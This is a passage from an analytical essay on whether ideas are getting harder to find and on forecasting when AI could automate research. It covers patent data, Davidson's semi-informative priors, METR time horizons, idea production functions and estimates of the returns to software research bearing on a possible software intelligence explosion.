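| 2007–2012 | −6 | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| 2012–2017 | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |

Patents contributed between 1 and 4 points in every period, with no downward trend. The last column shows the growth that Fort and colleagues say has become harder to find. It fell after the early 1990s, but it was even lower in the first period, and part of the 1987–1992 peak comes from adding financial firms to the sales data. In a related analysis of sales per worker, the growth not linked to patents ended close to its 1977 level. The data therefore don't show a steady decline over the full 45 years.

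### How both results can hold

Research effort can become less productive of growth and more productive of patents at the same time:

growth per research dollar = patents per research dollar × growth per patent

If growth stayed flat while research spending rose about 2.9-fold, growth per dollar fell to roughly 0.34 of its earlier level. Patents per dollar rose 1.5-fold, so growth per patent must have fallen to about 0.23 of its earlier level. Bloom and colleagues measure growth per dollar, and Fort and colleagues show that its decline since 1977 comes from the fall in growth per patent.

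Researchers disagree about why each patent is now associated with less growth. The average patent may contain less of an idea, since patent counts also depend on the law and on business strategy. Fort and colleagues reply that if patents had got worse, the link between a firm's patents and its growth should have weakened, but it strengthened. When a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in the first period and 3.7 points faster in the last.

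That reply is weaker than it looks, because a patent can help one firm by hurting another. Bloom and colleagues mention "me too" drugs, which can take sales from a rival's treatment while being only slightly better for patients. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, found signs of such competition in Census data on manufacturers from 1976 to 2018. Firms' returns on research rose sharply, but so did rivalry between their technologies, and research seems to have become obsolete faster. Under those conditions, research can become more profitable for firms without making the economy grow faster.

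Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be learning less from one another's ideas. Large companies may be better at keeping rivals from using what they invent, and companies with more than 10,000 employees produced about 70% of breakthrough patents in the 1970s, 59% in the 1990s and about 70% again in the 2010s. Some of the missing growth may also be abroad. A firm that designs a product in California and makes it in Asia adds a patent to the American count, but the panel includes only sales by its American establishments.

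These factors can't explain the decline in research productivity within single technologies, because transistors per chip and bushels per acre are physical measures that don't depend on market share, regulation or where a factory stands. The 18-fold rise in the effort behind Moore's law is therefore stronger evidence about the difficulty of research than the 41-fold figure for the economy, which also reflects everything else that affects productivity. But it covers only one technology, and Fort and colleagues' data are consistent with new fields having made up for much of the decline in old ones.

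### What more researchers would add

If ideas are harder to find, more researchers can make up for it. Holden Karnofsky, in *Why it matters if ideas get harder to find*, regards the growing difficulty as natural and expects stagnation unless something like population growth offsets it. AI could add researchers much faster than population growth does. Keeping American growth constant requires research effort to double every 13 years, so a tenfold increase, or 3.3 doublings, would cover about 43 years of the needed increases. If the increase arrived all at once, growth would jump and then fade as the new researchers used up the easier ideas, unless their number kept rising.

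If the obstacle is that firms and markets don't make full use of ideas, the same increase has less effect. Suppose AI had tripled the contribution of patents to growth in 2012–2017, from 2 percentage points to 6, and changed nothing else. Patenting firms' sales would have grown by 10% over five years instead of 6%, or about 2% a year instead of 1.2%. By Fort and colleagues' elasticity, tripling a firm's patents is associated with a tenfold increase in its research spending. The true gain could be larger, because the example leaves out any benefit firms get from learning from other firms' patents, but Fort and colleagues suspect this learning has declined.

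The second forecast also implies that AI would be more useful outside research. Coughter's account of Fort and colleagues' study describes regions with good university research where start-ups can't find their first customers and manufacturers can't find skilled technicians. Another thousand AI researchers would do little for such a region, but it might benefit a good deal from AI that trained technicians or helped small firms adopt new methods.

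## Predicting the date from base rates and technology trends

The most direct way to use history to predict the date when AI will be able to do research is to start from a base rate, which is how often people have achieved comparably ambitious goals per year of trying. Research productivity doesn't provide such a date.

### Counting the years without success

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used this approach to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person and at no greater cost. AGI is harder to achieve than the automation of AI research alone. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began, and learned each year only how much research people were doing and that nobody had built AGI yet. Davidson then asked what probability that person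 should give to AGI being built by 2036.

A traditional way to estimate the chance of AGI from past failures is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. After 64 years without AGI, from 1956 to 2020, the rule gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year and 20% for the 16 years to 2036. But it also implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten, even though ambitious projects rarely succeed that quickly.

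Davidson's version starts from a lower chance of success in the first year, 1/N, and reduces it with each failure. After n years without success:

chance of success next year = 1 / (N + n)

chance of success within the next k years = k / (N + n + k − 1)

Researchers tried without success for 70 years, from 1956 to 2026. If the first-year chance of success was 1 in 100, the yearly chance has now fallen to 1 in 170, and the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/179, or 5.6%. If the first-year chance was 1 in 300, the ten-year chance is 10/379, or 2.6%.

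In 1956, the same formula would have given ten-year chances of 9.2% and 3.2%. Seventy years of failure therefore lower the more optimistic forecast a good deal and barely change the other, since someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from its absence after a few decades. Davidson also tried counting each failure double, which cut the 2021 estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 6.4%, given a first-year chance of 1 in 100.

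### Which past projects to compare

The result depends almost entirely on the first-year chance, which Davidson estimated from four groups of earlier projects (reference classes). The last column below applies the formula to the 70 years up to 2026.

| Comparison | First-year chance | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of scientific fields, optimistic reading | 1/50 | 7.8% |
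| The same goals, conservative reading | 1/300 | 2.6% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 4.0% |
| Transformative technologies that scientists were pursuing in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 5.6% |

Davidson considered the ambitious goals most relevant and listed 11 that scientists had reached, after a median of 75 years. The list contains only successes, which is why the conservative reading is so much lower. The conjectures have the best data but are the least like AGI. The last group serves as a check, because scientists were pursuing perhaps ten transformative technologies in 2020, and a high chance for each would imply that several arrive every decade. Davidson called all these arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300.

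The start date matters less, unless it is very early. Davidson chose 1956 because of that year's Dartmouth workshop, which people usually treat as the beginning of AI research. If the first-year chance is 1 in 100, moving the start to 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, raises the ten-year chance from 5.6% to 7.4%. Moving it to 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols, lowers the chance to 2.1%. A start in 5000 BCE would make it almost zero, but only if a Bronze Age year counts as much as a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern years.

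Counting research effort instead of years has a larger effect. Suppose the total amount of AI research ever done has doubled ten times since the field began and will double twice more in the next decade. That decade would be an eighth of the field's first 80 years but would contain a sixth of its 12 doublings. Davidson's central estimate for 2036 was 4% when counting years, 8% when counting researchers' work and 15% when counting the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems.

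Davidson combined these versions and allowed some probability that AGI is impossible. This gave a chance of AGI of about 8% by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

Davidson deliberately left out evidence of how close researchers were to AGI. As Davidson pointed out, this probably made the near-term estimates too high in 2021, because the best AI systems were still far from AGI. By 2026, the omission makes the estimates too low. AI systems learned to complete many research tasks by themselves between 2020 and 2026, but the formula counts those years only as six more failures and lowers the central estimate of the chance of AGI in the next year from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370.

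A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains Davidson's model, called the model useless because a "first trial" of AGI has no clear meaning or sensible probability. Davidson had tested a related worry by modelling AGI as a series of steps that researchers must complete in order. After a few decades, the yearly chances in the two models agreed to within a factor of two. The results therefore don't depend much on treating research as repeated attempts, but they do depend on the first-year chance, which is harder to defend against the objection. Davidson's calculation is better at showing that decades of failure are weak evidence against AGI than at estimating when it will arrive.

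### Extending a technology's own curve

Forecasters have more evidence when a technology has its own measured record. As a forecasting method, Moore's law assumes that cost or performance changes by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright published in 1936, assumes that cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles.

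Wright's law and Moore's law often give the same forecast. If the cost of a product falls by 20% with each doubling of total production, and total production doubles every three years, the cost falls by about 7% a year. The forecasts differ when production speeds up. If total production starts doubling every year, Wright's law predicts that the cost will fall by 20% a year, while Moore's law still predicts 7%. Choosing between Moore's law and Wright's law resembles Davidson's choice between counting years and counting research.

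Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested Wright's law and Moore's law on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They fitted each formula to the early part of a technology's record and compared its predictions with what happened later. Wright's law was the most accurate. Moore's law came close because production in most of these industries had grown exponentially.

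Farmer and François Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, then worked out how large the errors should be. They treated progress as a steady trend plus a random shock each year. If the shocks are independent, the typical error in the logarithm of the cost is:

typical error = σ × √(τ + τ²/m)

Here σ is the size of a typical yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead being forecast and m is the number of years of past data. The term τ comes from future shocks, and τ²/m comes from not knowing the trend exactly. With shocks of 10% and 20 years of data, a typical forecast is off by a factor of 1.1 after one year, 1.3 after five and 1.9 after twenty. If the cost falls by 7% a year, an error of that last size shifts the date when it reaches a given level by about nine years. Farmer and Lafond found that shocks in neighbouring years were correlated in their 53 technologies,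 which makes the errors larger.

These tests cover technologies that lasted long enough to leave a record, so they probably make forecasting look easier than it is. Both laws also need a quantity that people already measure. In 1990 a forecaster could extrapolate the price of computing, but had no such trend for how much research computers could do, because they could do almost none. To get a date from the price, the forecaster needed a further assumption, such as that AGI would arrive once machines matched the brain's computing power. By Davidson's figures, that much computing power became affordable around 2000, so this assumption would have put AGI at least 25 years too early.

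### Sudden jumps

A curve also gives the wrong date if the technology suddenly leaps ahead of it. The research group AI Impacts looked for such leaps in nearly 40 historical trends (Katja Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). For each candidate, they extended the earlier trend to calculate how many years it would have taken to reach the new level. Ten events were clearly worth more than a century of progress at the old rate, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first atomic bombs and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

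About a third of the trends contained at least one of these large jumps. But AI Impacts had searched for trends that seemed likely to contain them, so the figure is at best an upper limit for technology in general. Many of the trends also cover long periods, so the chance of a jump in any one decade is much smaller.

Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them look bigger in slow fields. A 22% improvement equals a century of progress for a quantity that grows by 0.2% a year, while a quantity that doubles every seven months grows more than 100,000-fold in ten years. The result can also depend on what is measured. Atomic bombs represented thousands of years of progress in explosive power per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, though its evidence on cost was weak.

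The study is good evidence that large jumps happen, but a poor guide to how often to expect them. For AI, a change in the trend's slope may matter more than a single jump.

### How long a task AI can complete

METR now measures something close to the quantity that earlier forecasters lacked. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's "50% time horizon" as the length of task at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it, not by how long the AI takes.

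METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Its success rate on individual tasks of about that length can be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it completed about a third in every run and another third in none.

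Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, could complete tasks of about 4.9 hours with 50% reliability (uncertainty range 2.7 to 10.4 hours), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A few months later, Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of about four hours with 80% reliability, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. When METR added that model in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. METR (2026) had already acknowledged in January that its tests contained few tasks the newest models couldn't do. Naam also reports an estimate, derived indirectly from a general index of model capability, that the strongest available models can handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

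The time horizon used to double about every seven months. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reported that by early 2026 it was growing about tenfold a year, or doubling roughly every three and a half months. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, as reinforcement learning, one source of the gains, came to take up a large share of the computing budget. A METR employee had based forecasts on the older trend, which pointed to a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Within a month, those forecasts felt "much too conservative" to the employee (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*).

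ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative analysis, but that errors in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would shift a predicted date by only about five months if the horizon doubles every four months. The trend could still be biased if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler had no data to test.

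Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the measured trend may reflect how METR's tasks are spread, and difficulty could also rise unusually slowly or quickly beyond the lengths METR has tested.

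*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Models kept improving exponentially on some capabilities. But when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress is fastest on tasks whose answers a computer can check, which do not include choosing what to study next.

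### Research tasks inside a company

OpenAI measures how often AI agents succeed at tasks its own researchers give them, which is closer to real research than a benchmark. Between March and October 2026, the success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled to 46%, and OpenAI estimates that the rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users.

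Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so the tasks aren't a fixed test. OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may come from changes in those choices, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports. Success could rise without any improvement in AI if researchers learn which jobs agents do well and delegate more of those. The figures could also understate the improvement if researchers respond to better agents by delegating harder work.

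Naam argues that company data like these make the usual forecasts look far too optimistic. After an adjustment for vague requests and faulty tools, AI could complete real tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% reliability. Extrapolations of METR's trend gave tasks 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The gap is partly due to the 80% threshold. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, so the length they complete half the time must be near two hours. Someone who can check the results and discard the failures gets much more from such agents than the 16-minute figure suggests.

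The table shows when AI would reach 80% reliability on tasks that take a person a working month (about 167 hours), for two starting points and two growth rates.

| Starting point | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours on METR's tasks, early 2026 | early 2028 | mid-2029 |
| 16 minutes on OpenAI's tasks, October 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |

A 15-fold difference in the starting point moves the date by less than three years. The growth rate matters about as much, and it is uncertain for real work. Naam found that between June and October the 80% length at OpenAI grew much more slowly than METR's trend, so even the dates in the bottom row could be too early. However, four months is a short period for estimating a trend.

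These series are still better evidence about the date than centuries of patent counts, because they measure whether AI can do research tasks. Patent counts could look the same in 2026 whether AI could do 5% or 50% of those tasks. The new series also respond to changes in the technology within months. Their main weakness is that they are short. METR's covers about seven years and OpenAI's less than one, and under the formula for forecast errors, uncertainty grows quickly once a forecast extends further ahead than the data reach back.

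These figures also miss parts of research that researchers don't hand over as tasks. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. One said their own main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages of training still credited people with all the ideas. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents remain weak at planning experiments and that work they present as finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix. The figures don't cover laboratory work either.

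OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A straight line through its March and October success rates on two-to-four-hour tasks reaches 100% in about February 2028. But success rates usually level off as they approach 100%, and an S-shaped curve through the same two points reaches only 90% in early 2028 and 99% in mid-2029. On either curve, AI would succeed at most of these tasks by around OpenAI's target date. An automated researcher would also have to decide which tasks are worth doing, and no published data yet track that ability over time.

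## Estimating how much AI researchers would speed up progress

Even if forecasters knew when AI would automate research, they would still have to estimate how much faster technology would then advance. They usually do this by fitting an idea production function to historical data, then entering the amount of research that AI could do.

### The idea production function

The formula starts from the identity that growth equals research productivity times research effort, and adds two assumptions about how research productivity changes.

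Ideas get harder to find as technology improves. If A is the technology level, research productivity falls in proportion to A^β, so a larger β means it falls faster. Bloom and colleagues estimated a β of 2.4 for the American economy, which means that doubling the technology level cuts research productivity by a factor of 2^2.4, or about 5.3.

The other assumption is that researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work, so research effort S contributes S^λ to progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a year. If λ is 3/4, they make only 68% more, and a hundred times as many researchers make 32 times as much.

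Together, these assumptions give the idea production function:

growth rate of A = c × S^λ × A^(−β)

The constant c adjusts for the units. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) traces the formula to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones about TFP. Economists have since applied it to chips, crops and medicine.

Growth stays constant only if additional research exactly offsets the growing difficulty, so S^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. That condition gives the steady growth rate:

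steady growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of S

If research effort rises by 4% a year, technology grows by 0.75/2.4 × 4% = 1.25% a year. This is roughly the historical American pattern, in which research effort kept rising but the growth rate did not.

Now suppose AI raises research effort tenfold overnight and effort then stays at that level. Growth jumps by a factor of 10^0.75, or 5.6, from 1.25% to 7.0% a year. As long as S is constant, A^β rises in a straight line. If A starts at 1, the level after ten years is:

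A^2.4 = 1 + 2.4 × 0.070 × 10 = 2.69, so A = 2.69^(1/2.4) = 1.51

Technology improves by 51% over the decade, compared with 13% on the old trend. That is about 33 years of normal progress in ten. But growth drops to 2.6% a year by the end of the decade, and after 27 years it falls below the original 1.25%.

### Three centuries in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the same formula and exponents, but in their estimate, research effort keeps growing. In their conservative scenario, AI matches total human research output at the point when limits on electricity stop companies from training AI with more computing power. They also assume that AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. Algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient every year, and the computing power available for running AI doubles. Together, these multiply the amount of research done by AI by five each year, and by about ten million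 over a decade.

They calculate from this that technology would improve about 50-fold in the decade, equal to more than 300 years of normal progress. The improvement is 49-fold if effort rises in yearly steps, but 33-fold, or about 280 years of progress, if it grows smoothly. The table uses the smooth calculation to show how the result changes with the growth in effort.

| Yearly growth in research effort | Effort after ten years | Technology after ten years | Equivalent years of normal progress |
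|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (normal) | 1.5 times | 1.13 times | 10 |
| Twofold | 1,000 times | 2.8 times | 81 |
| Threefold | 59,000 times | 7.8 times | 160 |
| Fivefold (conservative scenario) | 10 million times | 33 times | 280 |
| 25-fold (aggressive scenario) | 95 trillion times | 3,800 times | 660 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that effort must roughly double every year to produce a century of progress in a decade. The smooth calculation gives a slightly higher growth rate, a factor of about 2.2 a year.

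The growth in effort affects the estimate much more than the individual exponents do. Economists are unsure whether λ is nearer 0.5 or 1, but any pair of exponents has to reproduce past growth, so a lower λ comes with a lower β. The conservative scenario yields 15-fold progress with λ at 0.5 and β at 1.6, and 48-fold progress with λ at 1 and β at 3.2. Both amount to more than two centuries of progress in a decade.

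The ratio of the exponents comes from the historical record, and the rest of the forecast comes from recent trends in chips and algorithms. If those trends slowed to a doubling every year, the forecast would be 81 years of progress instead of 280, even with the same historical ratio.

The formula's shape is another assumption. MacAskill and Moorhouse test it in a footnote with an alternative they credit to the economist Phil Trammell, in which growth depends on the logarithm of research effort instead of a power of it. If effort rises by 10%, growth rises by just over 7% in both versions. But if effort rises ten-million-fold, the power version multiplies growth by 178,000, before any allowance for ideas becoming harder to find, while the logarithmic version multiplies it by 13.

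If effort grew fivefold a year, the logarithmic version would give about 70 years of progress in the decade, even if ideas never got harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear under this version. They still think that much progress is likely, partly because AI researchers could have advantages over people that neither version includes.

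### When faster progress sustains itself

The estimates so far assume that AI research effort grows at a rate chosen in advance. But AI that improves AI software also increases research effort, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more copies. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates this by making the amount of AI labour proportional to the level of software while holding computing power constant.

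If S is proportional to A, the formula becomes:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

When λ is greater than β, each improvement raises the growth rate and growth becomes explosive, but when λ is smaller, growth slows down. Economists therefore look at whether the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research, or r, is above or below 1.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with an AI system that writes one paper a month. After two months and two papers, software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four systems need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of systems keeps doubling.

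But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two systems finish them in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. In theory, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the doublings speed up only if each needs less than twice as many papers as the last.

Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) extend the condition to partial automation and to several fields that help one another. They use a β of 3.1 for the economy as a whole, 0.2 for chips and about 1 for software. The value for chips is by far the lowest because the effort behind Moore's law, despite rising 18-fold, grew by only 6.7% a year, while the number of transistors per chip grew by 35% a year. Dividing 6.7 by 35 gives 0.19.

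Their model gives thresholds of 13%, 17% and 20% for the share of research tasks that AI must take over before growth becomes explosive. A simplified calculation gives the same numbers. Suppose AI does a share f of the tasks in chip research and the number of human researchers stays the same. A 1% rise in AI effort then raises research effort by f%, which eventually improves chips by f/0.2%, or 5f%. Better chips mean more AI effort. The loop keeps itself going if that first 1% leads to at least another 1%, so 5f has to be at least 1:

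- chip research only: f = 1/5 = 20%
- chip and software research: f = 1/(5 + 1) = 17%
- the same share of tasks throughout the economy: f = 1/(5 + 1 + 0.5 + 1) = 13%

In the last line, 0.5 stands for research on all other technology, which makes the economy richer and so able to buy more chips. It is 1/3.1, or 0.32, plus an amount for the extra capital that a richer economy builds up. The final 1 stands for AI doing the same share of ordinary work, which also raises output.

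These thresholds are low mainly because β for chips is only 0.2. If it were 0.4, the thresholds would rise to 40%, 29% and 20%. The calculation also assumes that the tasks left to people never hold up the rest, however much AI effort there is.

At Anthropic, AI completed 26% of research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, which is above all three thresholds. But Anthropic mostly does software research, and for software alone, with β at about 1, the threshold is 100%, or complete automation.

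Forecasters need to know how far r is above 1, because a value just over that threshold doesn't mean that an explosion is near. If r is 1.05 and the first doubling of software takes a year, the doubling time takes about 15 years to fall to six months. If r is 3 and the first doubling takes a month, the formula reaches infinity in less than three months.

### How well the past determines the exponents

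The easiest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. From 1948 to 2014, American TFP grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, which gives an estimate of 0.27. This method can be badly wrong if either series hasn't settled into steady growth.

Erdil and colleagues show this with Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test every proposed change by having versions play each other. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. A statistical model fitted to 255 measurements of the program's strength gives an r of 0.83. The first estimate implies an explosion. The second doesn't, but it is too imprecise to rule one out.

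The problem with the American data is different. Research effort and TFP both rose steadily for decades, with a correlation of 0.974. This pattern could arise if research has a strong effect on growth and ideas get harder to find quickly, or if research has a weak effect and ideas get harder to find slowly. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 66 yearly observations contain only as much information about the separate exponents as three independent observations would. Their best estimates are 5.4 for β and 1.3 for λ, with standard errors of 2.5 and 0.8.

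Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort has no effect on productivity. That seems very unlikely on general grounds, and they don't argue for it. But since these data can't rule it out, the belief in a strong effect comes from elsewhere. If λ is above zero, the ratio is estimated much more precisely than either exponent, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06.

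Earlier studies disagree widely about the exponents. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists estimates of the exponent on research from 0.10 to 0.85. The studies' estimates of the exponent on existing knowledge imply values of β from about 1 to below zero. A negative β would mean that each discovery makes the next one easier. Several of these studies rely on patent counts.

The table gives Erdil and colleagues' estimates of r. A SAT solver is a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Linear programming finds the best plan within fixed limits. Reinforcement learning trains AI by rewarding successful attempts.

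| Field | Estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| American economy | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The evidence for the last four is much weaker than for the first two. For each, Erdil and colleagues had only a single average rate of progress, covering between four and 21 years, and a count of people who had published papers on the subject. They combined these with a deliberately vague starting assumption about the exponents. A single average can't show whether progress sped up or slowed during the period. The median estimates of λ are also all above 1, which implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double progress, and that is hard to believe.

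MacAskill and Moorhouse cite this survey for their claim that doubling research effort generally more than doubles software performance. The central estimates for those four fields support the claim. But in chess, the field with the best data, doubling effort appears to less than double performance.

Fast progress may attract effort as well as result from it, because researchers and volunteers move into fields that look promising. Economists usually deal with this by finding a factor that changes effort but has no other influence on progress, such as an unrelated change in funding. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a factor in chess but didn't find one.

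### Fixed computing power and the returns to software research

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for language models, the most relevant case, in two ways. The first uses the number of published papers to measure research effort and gives a central value above 1, but paper counts leave out a good deal, such as ideas borrowed from computer vision. The second uses OpenAI's computing power and staff since late 2022.

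In continuously compounded terms, computing power grew at a rate of 1.3 (3.7-fold a year), staff at 0.85 (2.3-fold) and software efficiency at 1.1 (threefold). Ho and Whitfill gave computing power a weight of about two-thirds, its approximate share of research spending. The calculation is:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.95

This estimate is almost exactly at the dividing line of 1, but it comes from a period when computing power was growing quickly. In a software explosion, AI researchers would multiply while the number of chips stayed about the same. Labour counts for a third of research effort, so if only labour grows, r falls to 0.32. The same adjustment also brings Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning below 1.

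This estimate is also incomplete, because it leaves out research at universities and other companies, whose ideas OpenAI uses too. Effort there has probably grown more slowly than at OpenAI, so including it would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise r.

Forethought reaches a more optimistic figure from much the same evidence. It starts with Erdil and colleagues' estimate for computer vision and raises it by up to a factor of two for improvements on top of better training methods, such as faster ways of running a model. It then raises the estimate by up to another factor of two for new abilities that measures of efficiency miss. This gives an r between 1 and 4, which Forethought reduces to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed computing power.

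Both adjustments are reasonable guesses, not measurements, and together they can change the answer from slowing progress to an explosion. Forethought also expects AI to work around a chip shortage by designing better experiments and learning more from small ones. Ho and Whitfill's calculation leaves this out. By contrast, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes a formula in which even unlimited AI labour makes software progress only about 30 times as fast.

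### How fast software improves

All these estimates depend on the rate of software progress, which researchers measure by how much less computing power an AI system needs each year to reach the same performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. It estimates about a sixfold improvement a year, higher than earlier work but broadly consistent with it.

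The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It compares models from 2023 to 2025 and tracks the least computing power that any of them had needed to reach a given level of capability. By this measure, efficiency improved 16- to 60-fold a year. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that most of this improvement depends on two or three models, including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of computing power to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could therefore match them with much less. The commenter expected that excluding those two or three models would bring the result close to earlier estimates.

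A much lower figure is also possible. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested individual improvements and found that most of the gains appear only in large models. At 2023 levels of computing power, 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from replacing an older type of neural network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. For small models, total progress over a decade may have been only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware.

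If an invention helps companies with more computing power more, part of what looks like software progress comes from the growth of computing power. That part would be missing from an intelligence explosion without new chips. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the individually tested improvements account for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but only a 2.6-fold gain, or about 9% a year, is independent of scale.

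The next table shows the results of using these rates in Ho and Whitfill's formula, with their figures for staff and computing power unchanged. The rates cover different periods and types of progress, so the results are only a rough test of how much the choice of rate matters.

| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | r | r with fixed computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09-fold (gains independent of scale) | 0.08 | 0.03 |
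| Twofold (low end of the 2024 study) | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Threefold (Ho and Whitfill) | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Sixfold (Ho and colleagues) | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| 16-fold (MIRI, low) | 2.41 | 0.80 |
| 60-fold (MIRI, high) | 3.56 | 1.19 |

Software progress is uncertain enough that r could be above or below 1. With fixed computing power, only the highest rate is enough for an explosion. At the two lowest rates in the last column, each doubling of software would take at least 16 times as long as the one before, so progress would quickly slow to almost nothing.

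Research effort is nearly as hard to measure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the number of staff grew about 140% a year at AI companies, but 23% a year across the whole sector. If software improves threefold a year and staff are the only input, r is 1.3 using the first growth rate and 5.3 using the second. Nobody has established which group produced the progress.

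Estimating efficiency also requires knowing how much computing power went into each model, which companies rarely publish. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Jared Kaplan of Anthropic (December 2026), says that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Overestimating by the same factor every year would not change the estimated rate of progress, but if the error has grown, efficiency has improved faster than outsiders think.

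Ho and Whitfill also assumed that software had progressed at a constant rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The measures track ability rather than efficiency, but the acceleration makes it harder to defend a single average rate from 2022 onward.

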